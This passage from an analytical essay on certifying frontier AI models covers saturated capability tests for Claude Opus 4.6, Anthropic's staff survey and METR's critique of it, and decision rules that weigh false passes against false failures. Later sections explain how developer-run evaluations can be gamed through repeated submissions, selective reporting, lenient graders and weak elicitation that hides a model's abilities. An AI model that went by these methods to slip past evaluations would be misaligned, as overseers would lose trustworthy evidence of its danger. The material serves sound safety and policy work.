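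Errors can also make models look more capable than they are in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% time horizons inferred from benchmarks with those that companies observed in their own work. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Overestimates are safer than underestimates for a certifier worried about passing a dangerous model, but errors this large could cause many safe models to fail.

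### The saturated tests of Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic could rule this out if the model scored below set limits on a set of automated tests.

| Task | Limit for ruling out | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times | 190 times |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
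| Improving a weaker model's score on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Training a four-legged robot | 12 | 22 |
| Small research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 66% |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version (lower is better) | error of 5.3 | error of 5.86 |

Opus 4.6 fell short only on the hardest versions of two tasks, and Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold. With an experimental set of tools, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup of the low-level code, more than twice its result with the standard tools. This suggested that weak tools, rather than the model, might be limiting its performance. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup.

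Exceeding these limits did not prove that the model could replace a researcher. On a set of 45 harder software problems meant to detect a lower level of autonomy, it solved an average of 21.24, just under the pass mark of 22.5. The model did well on tests for a higher threshold but narrowly missed the mark on one for a lower threshold, so the tests don't measure a single scale of ability.

Anthropic's tests in other fields were also reaching their limits. Opus 4.6 was its first model to exceed the lower limits on all six short computational biology tasks. It also solved nearly all the hacking tasks in Cybench when given 30 tries at each. Anthropic said it could no longer use its existing cyber benchmarks to track progress, although its policy had no formal cyber threshold.

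Anthropic fell back on a survey for AI research, but in biology it could still use trials with people. Experts using Opus 4.6 wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus that contained an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning, but it lowered that limit to 1.8 after consulting experts. The new limit makes a warning less likely, though 6.6 would not have triggered one under either limit.

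### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether there was a better than even chance that, within three months, Opus 4.6 could serve as a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. It asked them to assume that scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, would improve. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

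Some of the five who gave positive answers had contradicted themselves elsewhere, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

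If these were 16 independent draws from a large population of similar staff, the 95% upper bound on the share who would answer yes would be

1 − 0.05<sup>1/16</sup> = 17%

With the original five positive answers, the bound would be about 55%. Both figures concern how many people hold an opinion, and most of those people could be wrong, so neither is the probability that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher.

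The answers were not independent either. The respondents worked for the same company, used the same model with similar tools, and had probably heard many of the same things about it. They answered the same questionnaire, so any slant in its wording affected all of them. Even a correlation of 0.2 between respondents would make 16 answers equivalent to four independent ones and raise the upper bound from 17% to 53%. The follow-up conversations added another dependence, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers pointed to danger. Some of the other eleven might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds.

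Those conversations can greatly change how much evidence the survey provides. Suppose 60% of staff would answer yes about a model above the threshold, and 10% about a model below it. Five positive answers out of 16 would be about equally probable for either model, so they would provide almost no evidence. Zero positive answers would be more than 400,000 times as probable for a model below the threshold as for one above it. These rates are invented and the calculation assumes that staff answer independently, but the example shows that reclassifying five answers could turn an uninformative survey into apparently overwhelming evidence of safety.

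Anthropic certified Opus 4.6 as below the threshold, but described it as being in a "gray zone" and expected models in the near future to cross the threshold. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage, which was part of what its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed.

### METR's review

Anthropic relied on the same survey when it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence did not establish the conclusion. It also found that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer.

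METR prepared a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct this, but its main criticisms remained. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% would have ticked the same box. If all 16 respondents had believed there was a 40% chance, which is far from a very low risk, the survey would still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

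The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Respondents were told that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the threshold could be ruled out, and the key question appeared in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these minor problems. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it contacted, though METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

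METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had asked about the wrong level of ability. AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers, for example if it wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Even a perfect survey about replacing entry-level staff would not rule that out. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

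METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied substantially on its own test results and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. That is good evidence, but much of it didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. A certifier deciding before release would have had only the evidence METR found inadequate, plus whatever else Anthropic could supply. METR said it would probably have asked for much more information without the outside evidence.

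### Measuring the pace of research

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was asking how much its models accelerated its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the company's August risk report, Claude wrote a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products, and this made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

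Measuring the pace of research doesn't require choosing representative tasks, since it counts whatever help the models actually give. But it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without them, and it detects acceleration only after it has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential company evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the assessment's main finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

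METR's best estimate was right at Anthropic's current threshold, a twofold acceleration due in substantial part to automation, but the range extended well to either side. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, from which they calculate a 1.7-times speedup from AI alone. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on how one reads the threshold as well as on the data. Anthropic later declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models, which meant it did not have to settle the question by measurement.

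METR has built harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on these tasks. A year earlier, METR had treated horizons below 20 hours as reassuring. Evaluators can no longer use that argument to clear the newest models, though a horizon above 20 hours does not show that a model is dangerous, since METR never claimed that danger began there.

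The new tests also include work that software can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models still lack some of the judgment that research requires. Such tasks also make the tests depend on expert opinion again, because someone has to decide what counts as a useful design.

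### What expert judgment can establish

The best argument for expert judgment is that people who work with a model notice things that no test measures. Anthropic's staff thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for much entry-level research, but found that it lacked taste in choosing simple solutions, struggled to change its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic separately identified many real tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

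Such failures can be strong evidence against full automation. If a model can't do one essential part of a job, it can't do the whole job, however high its test scores. This evidence holds only if the failure persists with better tools, and several respondents thought the tools were part of the problem. The argument is also much weaker when the threshold is faster research rather than full automation, because a model can double the pace of research while still needing people for the parts it does badly.

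Replacing experts with automated tests wouldn't remove judgment. Anthropic based its limit of 0.6 for small research projects on the test designer's judgment, and Opus 4.6 exceeded it by about 0.01. A certifier who treated the limit as decisive would be relying on one expert's opinion, given before the results were in.

The main criticism is that expert judgment has no known error rate. For a test of 299 independent attempts, a certifier can calculate how often a model at the 1% threshold would pass. Nobody can do this for a panel of staff, because such panels haven't been tested on models known to be above or below the threshold. There was no positive control, meaning an AI known to be capable of replacing an Anthropic researcher.

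Some evidence suggests that people misjudge how AI affects their own work. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Overestimates like this would tend to cause false failures. But people could also underestimate a new model if they hadn't yet learned to use it well. In Anthropic's survey, estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Differences between jobs may explain some of this range, but it is hard to know how much.

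In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under its existing safeguards, but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down and that the company was relying on "vibes". Mowshowitz later complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report conceded several objections to its reasoning without changing its conclusions. This is a danger of holistic judgment. If the company doesn't say beforehand what evidence would change its mind, it can acknowledge each new doubt and still reach the same verdict.

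Companies could do more to find out how accurate their experts' forecasts are. METR recommended surveying more people, wording questions neutrally, and either offering an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents give their own percentage. Percentages would also let a company check the forecasts later. Anthropic asked what would be possible within three months, so by May 2026 it could have compared the answers with what its staff had built. A common measure of forecast accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

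After several models, a certifier could give more weight to experts whose forecasts had been reliable, but this record would come almost entirely from models below the threshold. An expert who always put the chance of a model being above the threshold at 1% would have an excellent score until the first model crossed it, and the certifier would have had no warning that this expert would miss that model.

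## What a false pass and a false failure cost, and the decision rule that follows

Suppose experts with a good forecasting record put the chance that a model is above a danger threshold at 1%. Whether to certify the model still depends on how bad each mistake would be. A 1% chance of releasing a somewhat better phishing tool may be worth taking, while a 1% chance of releasing a model that could help start a pandemic probably isn't. To decide, a certifier can combine the forecast with the loss ratio, L, which is the loss from a false pass divided by the loss from a false failure.

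### Deriving the rule

Let a false failure cost 1, so that a false pass costs L, and let P be the probability that the model is dangerous. Certifying the model has an expected cost of P × L, because it does damage only if the model is dangerous. Refusing has an expected cost of 1 − P, because it does damage only if the model is harmless. Certifying is no worse than refusing when P × L ≤ 1 − P, which rearranges to

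P ≤ 1/(1 + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, L is 1 and the cutoff is 50%. If a false pass is 1,000 times as bad, the cutoff is about 0.1%. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same rule for factories. It treats guard bands, the margins engineers leave around a limit, as rough approximations to the rule. A safety margin for an AI model serves a similar purpose when nobody has calculated P.

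To find out how much evidence the rule requires, it helps to use odds. The prior odds are the odds of danger before the test, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the test result gives the odds after the test. Those odds must be at most 1/L, so the model passes if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

Kaur derives this formula and wants laboratories to publish L and the prior odds behind any claim of safety. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers a false pass 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, so the ratio must be at most 0.01. If a dangerous model answers 1% of test prompts harmfully and an acceptable one does so half as often, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If the dangerous model's rate is 0.01% and the acceptable model's is still half that, the regulator needs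 92,097.

Under the formula, once people agree on L and the prior odds, the burden of proof matters only if the two expected losses are exactly equal. Arguments about who should carry the burden are therefore often about L or the prior odds. Suppose a regulator may stop a model only if the evidence is at least 20 times as probable for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. That rule is right only if L times the prior odds is 1/20. With prior odds of 1 to 4, L would have to be 0.2, which makes a false failure five times as bad as a false pass. Hardly anyone would defend that for biological weapons. With prior odds of 1 to 2,000, L would be 100, which is much easier to defend. Making regulators prove danger is therefore reasonable for models that are almost certainly harmless, but hard to justify for a frontier model that has already set off warnings.

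### Why 95% is only a convention

A test at 95% confidence would pass a model at the danger threshold at most 5% of the time. The 95% doesn't account for the prior probability that the model is dangerous, or for how much harm a false pass would do.

A test of 299 clean attempts bounds a model's success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If a harmless model never succeeds at the task, this result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. With even prior odds, it justifies certification only if L is at most about 20. With prior odds of 1 to 999, that limit rises to about 20,000. The 95% level may therefore be far too lax or far too strict, and a certifier who uses it for every model and danger implicitly changes L each time.

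### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a certifier puts the prior odds of danger at 1 to 4 and L at 1,000. The likelihood ratio must then be at most 1/(1,000 × 0.25), or 0.004.

The certifier commissions independent elicitation campaigns, each of which finds the ability in 90% of dangerous models and wrongly reports it in 10% of safe ones. One clean campaign has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Two clean campaigns together have a ratio of about 0.012, which is still too high for the model to pass. Three have a ratio of about 0.0014, so the model passes, and the chance that it is dangerous has fallen from 20% to about 0.03%.

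Suppose the campaigns find the ability only half the time, perhaps because the positive control was easier to elicit than the model. Each clean campaign then has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, and three together have a ratio of about 0.17. The chance of danger is still about 4%, some 40 times the cutoff, and the model needs ten clean campaigns to pass. A certifier who trusted the 90% figure would wrongly pass it after three, even though the formula is correct.

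| Prior odds of danger | L | Ratio must be at most | Clean campaigns needed, 90% detection | Clean campaigns needed, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 10 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 99 | 1,000 | 0.099 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 to 99 | 1,000,000 | 0.000099 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 to 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 to 4 | 1,000,000 | 0.000004 | 6 | 22 |
| 1 to 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
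| 1 to 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 to 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 7 | 24 |

The detection rate usually matters more than L. With good testers, each campaign divides the odds by nine, so making L a thousand times larger adds only three or four campaigns. A certifier who doesn't know whether L is 1,000 or 10,000 can cover the higher value with one more good campaign, but may need seven more if it's unclear whether the detection rate is 90% or 50%.

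Treating the two detection rates as equally likely doesn't help much, because three clean campaigns then give a ratio of about 0.09 and the model needs nine to pass. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the testers have the lower detection rate, so the certifier can't be much more confident in a clean result than in the testers who produced it.

Extra campaigns also cause false failures. A harmless model has a 73% chance of getting through three campaigns without a false alarm, but a 35% chance with ten. The formula also works for mixed records. With 90% detection, a report of the ability multiplies the odds that the model has it by nine and cancels one clean campaign, so four clean campaigns out of five give the same odds as three out of three. This assumes that the developer submits the same model only once and reports every campaign.

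### The same choice in drug approval

Drug regulators have long had to weigh these two mistakes. For a test that looks only for benefit, the usual American standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Trial designers typically aim for an 80% chance of approving an effective drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, call both numbers somewhat arbitrary and trace them to quality control in manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does far less damage than denying patients an effective treatment.

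They looked for the trial design that would do the least total harm to patients. They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on the deaths and disability it causes, and scored the side effects of an ineffective drug at 0.07. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, so failing to approve a drug that works is about ten times as bad as approving one that doesn't. Prostate cancer, which mostly has effective treatments, scored 0.05. In the terms used here, L is about 0.1 for pancreatic cancer and 1.4 for prostate cancer.

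*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the final version of the study, puts the best error rate for pancreatic cancer at 23.9% to 27.8%, roughly ten times the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, the best rate is 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard is too lax. The earlier version gives rates between these for other serious conditions, such as 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

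The rate can be as strict as about 1% with an L of only 1.4 because the researchers also chose the size of the trial, and a larger trial reduces both errors. They included a penalty for each additional patient, because a longer trial delays a good drug for everyone. With 3.7 million prostate cancer patients to protect, the best trial has about 2,400 people in each group. For pancreatic cancer, with about 23,000 patients who can't wait, it has about 1,000. An AI certifier could similarly require longer tests of a model meant for a billion users than of one meant for a few vetted laboratories.

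Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated when it would be best to use the conventional standard, which has a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug and a 90% chance of approving an effective one. It would suit a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases they studied. Regulators who used this standard without stating how they weighed the two errors had in effect chosen a weighting that suited none of these diseases.

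The study simplifies by giving every drug the same side effects and assuming that a drug entering the main trial has even odds of working. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a dying patient who tries an unproven drug mostly risks their own health, not other people's.

### Deterred harm and deterred benefit

In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the legal economist Louis Kaplow makes a similar complaint about courts. He suspects that civil courts require a probability above 50% largely because 50% is an obvious number to choose, the only others being 0% and 100%. Doctors, by contrast, might give a cheap, harmless treatment to someone who probably doesn't need it, but they want to be nearly certain before they operate.

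When a court punishes past conduct, Kaplow thinks the standard of proof should depend mainly on how it changes people's behavior. Making liability easier to prove deters harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless acts by people who fear a mistaken verdict. Weak evidence should therefore be enough when the harmful acts do extreme damage and are easy to deter, and few useful acts would be lost. In the opposite case, the evidence should be very strong. These effects have little to do with whether a particular defendant is more likely than not to have committed the act.

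Licensing is simpler, because the official decides what may happen next, and it is the closer parallel to a gate for AI models. Kaplow compares the harm prevented and the benefit lost by refusing applications that have a given strength of evidence against them. Each is the number of applicants of the relevant type, harmful or benign, multiplied by how often they produce such evidence and by how much is at stake in each case. Dividing one by the other gives the product of the prior odds, the likelihood ratio and the loss ratio, which is the rule derived above. Kaplow's example is a driving test, which should be harder to pass for someone who wants to transport hazardous substances than for an ordinary driver.

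Kaplow also corrects two common mistakes about the costs. A dangerous activity usually has some benefits, which reduce the cost of a false pass. If a model above the threshold would do $10 billion of damage and $1 billion of good, the net loss is $9 billion. And high stakes alone don't justify a strict standard, because multiplying both costs by the same number leaves L unchanged. If more capable AI models could cause worse pandemics but also cure more diseases, a certifier would have to know whether the harm or the benefit was growing faster before tightening the rule.

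Many licenses also affect what people do before they apply. Drug companies choose what to research partly by their chances of approval, and Kaplow would count both the harmful and the useful projects that a strict standard discourages. A strict standard for AI models might lead developers to remove virology papers from their training data, which would prevent some danger before any testing. It might also lead them to abandon a useful biology model that would have passed. Calculating L for one finished model leaves out both effects. Publishing the standard in advance should improve the balance between them, since developers would know which projects to avoid.

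### What a false pass costs

AI developers rarely state the costs they have in mind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that established risk management starts from an explicit level of tolerable risk, whereas AI developers mostly set capability thresholds. OpenAI goes a little further by putting rough numbers on severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions). Stelling and colleagues gave it partial credit for this but still wanted a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of harm.

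A definition like OpenAI's at least permits a rough estimate. Suppose the harm would be $500 billion and an unnecessary delay would cost society $500 million. If every dangerous model that passes caused the full harm, L would be 1,000. If only one in ten did, the expected cost of a false pass would be $50 billion and L would be 100. With prior odds of 1 to 4, two good clean campaigns would then be enough instead of three. People who argue about AI risk often use the worst case instead of the expected loss, which can make L far too large.

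Irreversibility pushes L back up. A developer can release a wrongly refused model later, after better tests, and still get most of its benefits, but nobody can undo the deaths from a pandemic. L is lower if the company can switch the model off at the first sign of harm, so it could be right to certify a model for use on the company's own servers but refuse to certify the same model for open publication.

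A company's own estimate of L will tend to be too low, even if the company is honest and its tests are excellent. The company bears much of the cost of a delay, but if its model causes a disaster, it can lose at most what it owns, and most of the damage falls on other people.

### What a false failure costs

Delay can also do great harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths.

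His simplest model counts only people alive now. They have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Each person would lose 40 years if a superintelligence were launched and killed everyone, and 1,360 years if a safe one were never launched. L is therefore about 0.03, and launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%.

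That number depends on comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever. If instead a refusal meant waiting one year, after which developers would know how to make the system safe, about 62 million people would die during the wait, at 170,000 a day. Even if a superintelligence could have saved them all, a fatal launch would kill more than 8 billion. Measured in lives, L is then about 130 and the cutoff is about 0.75%. Whether a false failure means a year's delay or a permanent ban matters more here than any moral disagreement about whose lives to include.

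Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for waiting, usually recommend a delay of a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many cases the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which favors gating release over halting training. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes postponing superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

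Refusing one ordinary model would do far less harm than any of this. Customers could usually use an older model or a competitor's, and medical research would continue. Bostrom's figures apply mainly to a long halt on the most capable systems, and even then only if the next system would have cured most diseases.

Delay also leaves investment idle. If a $100 billion data center loses a fifth of its value each year, leaving it idle for a month costs about $1.7 billion, though its owner could reduce that loss by using the computers for something else. The effects could spread well beyond the owners, since AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) describes optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year. But a fall in one company's share price overstates the cost to society if its customers move to a competitor.

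The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 offers some evidence of what a short refusal costs a company. The forecasting firm FutureSearch modeled Anthropic's finances during and after the 18-day suspension. Its pessimistic forecast of the company's valuation 90 days ahead rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion once the government relented, while its median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch judged that half to three quarters of the damage to the worst-case outlook had been reversed. The rest reflected fear of another suspension. These are one firm's forecasts, but they fit the idea that a company can mostly recover from a short false failure, and that unpredictable refusals do more lasting damage than predictable ones.

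Refusing to certify a model can also give the lead to rivals outside the agreement, such as companies in a country that hasn't joined a halt. The refused company always loses when this happens, but everyone else loses only if the rival is more careless or more hostile, and how much they lose depends on how far ahead the rival gets. A certifier should also count the risk that officials will use refusals to punish a company they dislike. Kaplow notes that demanding strong evidence makes this abuse harder, but that it is hard to tell in advance which cases need the protection.

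### Whether any model could pass if the loss is catastrophic

If a false pass could cause human extinction, and one counts all the future people who might have lived, L may be so large that the cutoff is practically zero. No test could then justify certification under this rule.

One reply is that refusing to certify a model doesn't remove the risk of catastrophe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the risk of launching with the background risks that continue during a delay. If either choice can lead to the same catastrophe, its size cancels out of the comparison. Suppose releasing a dangerous model brings a 1% chance of extinction, and refusing brings an extra chance of 1 in 10,000 because a careless rival might get there first. Then certifying is safer if the probability that the model is dangerous is below 1%.

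The logic is sound, but a developer can very easily exaggerate its estimate of the danger from a rival. Every developer can describe its competitors as careless and use them to justify going ahead. The argument is also much weaker after a well-enforced halt, because the agreement exists to stop those rivals, who also have to pass the gate.

Others object to counting the distant future at all. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* points out that people deciding on housing rules, surgery or war don't accept terrible harm now because of calculations about the very long term, since nobody can predict effects that far ahead. This is a good reason to distrust most such calculations, but it is less persuasive about extinction, because we don't need to know what future people would do to know that extinction would prevent it.

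L can be large but finite without settling that dispute. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million and ignores future generations. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's average output. If the risk were spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5% of national income each year to reduce it. If a false pass would certainly kill everyone and a false failure would cost $1,000 per person, L would be 10,000. With prior odds of 1 to 4, four good, independent clean campaigns would still be enough.

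People's tolerance for such a gamble depends heavily on how much they value extra wealth. In slides on the same subject, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for very fast economic growth. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the acceptable risk is 33%. If further consumption matters less to people who are already comfortable, it falls to 2% or lower. It rises to about 25% if AI would also halve the death rate, since people would then be trading one risk of dying for another. A difference this large suggests that certifiers should state which benefits they are counting before they give a value for L.

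Safeguards can also reduce L. If filters and monitoring would prevent 90% of the expected harm from a dangerous model, L falls tenfold. But there must also be evidence that the safeguards work, and a jailbreak that defeats them could quickly restore most of the original loss. Holding a model back for a limited time may also help. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models releases in which a leading developer loses something for each period it waits. In its simulations, immediate public release led to a race that left nobody better protected, while a temporary gap in capability made society better off. A limited wait was best only when the loss from waiting fell within a certain range.

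Even when L is huge, the rule can pass some models, because they are almost certainly harmless before any test. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous would pass untested with L at 100,000. Strong models are harder to pass, mainly because of the quality of the evidence. Suppose again that testers miss a dangerous ability 10% of the time and that half of those misses come from a blind spot they all share. However many clean campaigns they run, the likelihood ratio never falls below about 0.065. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the model can pass only if L is below about 60. For a frontier model and a catastrophic danger, the objection may therefore be right in practice until someone finds a different kind of evidence.

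### When the parties agree on neither the prior nor L

A developer and a regulator can disagree about both the prior odds and L and still reach the same decision, because the formula uses only their product. If one side puts the prior odds at 1 to 100 and L at 10,000, and the other puts the prior odds at 1 to 1 and L at 100, both need a likelihood ratio of 0.01. They should compare their products before arguing about either number.

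If the parties disagree about L times the prior odds, the testers can publish the likelihood ratio and let each side apply its own values. Three good clean campaigns have a ratio of 1/729, so anyone whose product is 729 or less should accept the model. The parties can also agree on a range, for example prior odds between 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and L between 100 and 10,000. The most lenient combination requires one clean campaign and the strictest requires five. A model with five clean campaigns passes under any values in that range. With one to four, the verdict depends on whose values the certifier uses, so the burden of proof determines which side loses while they disagree.

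The prior odds can be based on evidence. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the FDA's decision to treat a prior as information from before the study, and points out that designers of conventional trials already use such information to choose a sample size. For an AI model, this information could include its predecessor's scores, the computing power used in training and the record of similar models. A developer will tend to choose evidence that makes its model look harmless, so both sides should fix the prior before they see the test results.

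Some people prefer not to use a prior. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, builds on Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, which evaluates a rule by how well it would perform in each possible situation. Under minimax regret, one version of this approach, one chooses the rule whose worst expected loss from a mistake is smallest. With L at 1,000 and the good campaigns of the earlier example, requiring three clean campaigns gives an expected loss of 1 if the model is dangerous, which is as large as the loss from refusing every harmless model. Requiring four reduces that to 0.1, while the expected loss if the model is harmless is 0.34. Requiring five raises the expected loss for a harmless model to 0.41, so four is best by this criterion.

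This is only one campaign more than the earlier answer, and it required no agreement about how likely danger was. But it still needs a value for L, and it would require the same four campaigns for a tiny model as for the most capable one. Kaplow considers it harmful to leave prior probabilities out of licensing decisions, and compares doing so to interpreting a medical test without asking how common the disease is. Minimax regret is probably most useful for frontier models, where reasonable people's priors differ most and four campaigns are a small part of the development cost.

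L is partly a value judgment, so a legislature or the parties to an agreement should set it, not the testers. If they won't state a number, others can work out what their decisions imply, as Montazerhodjat and Lo did for drugs. Suppose a week-long test campaign finds a dangerous ability half the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If a certifier puts the prior odds of danger at 1 to 4 and approves a model after one such campaign finds nothing, that decision makes sense only if a false pass is at most about seven times as bad as a false failure.

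## Whether evidence produced by the developer can be relied on

The calculations so far assume that the certifier sees every result and that the testers did their best. But a developer that has to prove its model is safe usually chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report, and it can bias the outcome at each step without lying. If a team checks its test for bugs after a result that suggests danger but not after one that suggests safety, it will pass too many dangerous models even if everyone is honest. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had this flaw, because the company followed up only with the people whose answers pointed to danger.

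### Trying again until the model passes

Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a test. If its developer may submit it ten times, with a fresh and independent test each time, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 40%

With 14 submissions, it will more likely than not pass.

A certifier who sees only the successful test will badly misread it. Suppose a harmless model would pass each test 74% of the time. A single pass is then about 15 times as probable for the harmless model as for the dangerous one. But if the full record is nine failures followed by a pass, that record is about 7,800 times as probable for the dangerous model as for the harmless one.

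A developer can get the same advantage by running several different tests and reporting the best. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from drug regulation, where a placebo has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in one trial. Its chance of approval is 0.06% if two trials must both succeed, but rises to 4.94%, about 79 times as high, if one success in two is enough. The US Food and Drug Administration is usually stricter than that, but it approved the drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

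AI developers can also choose the grader. Kaur points out that a stricter grader that flags borderline answers will find a higher harm rate in the same model. Developers can also keep extending a test, as described earlier. A developer that recalculated the usual 95% bound after every trial and could keep testing indefinitely would eventually pass a model whose harm rate was exactly at the threshold.

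Weak elicitation can do more damage than any of this, and it requires nothing of the developer. The table shows its effect on a test with a 1% threshold that requires 299 attempts without a success.

| What the developer does | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Tests once, with full effort | 5% | 74% |
| Submits up to five times | 22% | 99.9% |
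| Submits up to ten times | 40% | over 99.9% |
| Tests once, drawing out a tenth of the true rate | 74% | 97% |

A certifier can count submissions, but a weak effort and a harmless model produce the same clean result.

### What a bluff is worth

Economists have worked out how strict a test must be to stop people from submitting products they know to be bad. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, considers an applicant who knows the quality of a product and a regulator who doesn't. The applicant pays c for a trial and gains b if the product passes. If a bad product passes with probability α, submitting it is profitable on average when α × b is greater than c. To deter such bluffs, the regulator must therefore keep the false-pass rate below

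c / b

Suppose a test costs $10 million and passing it is worth $1 billion. With a false-pass rate of 5%, a developer that submits a model it knows to be dangerous gains $40 million on average. At 1% it breaks even, and at 0.5% it loses $5 million. Bates and colleagues make the same calculation for drugs and show what happens when companies can profit by submitting drugs they know are ineffective. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective drugs pass, 56% of the approved drugs will be ineffective.

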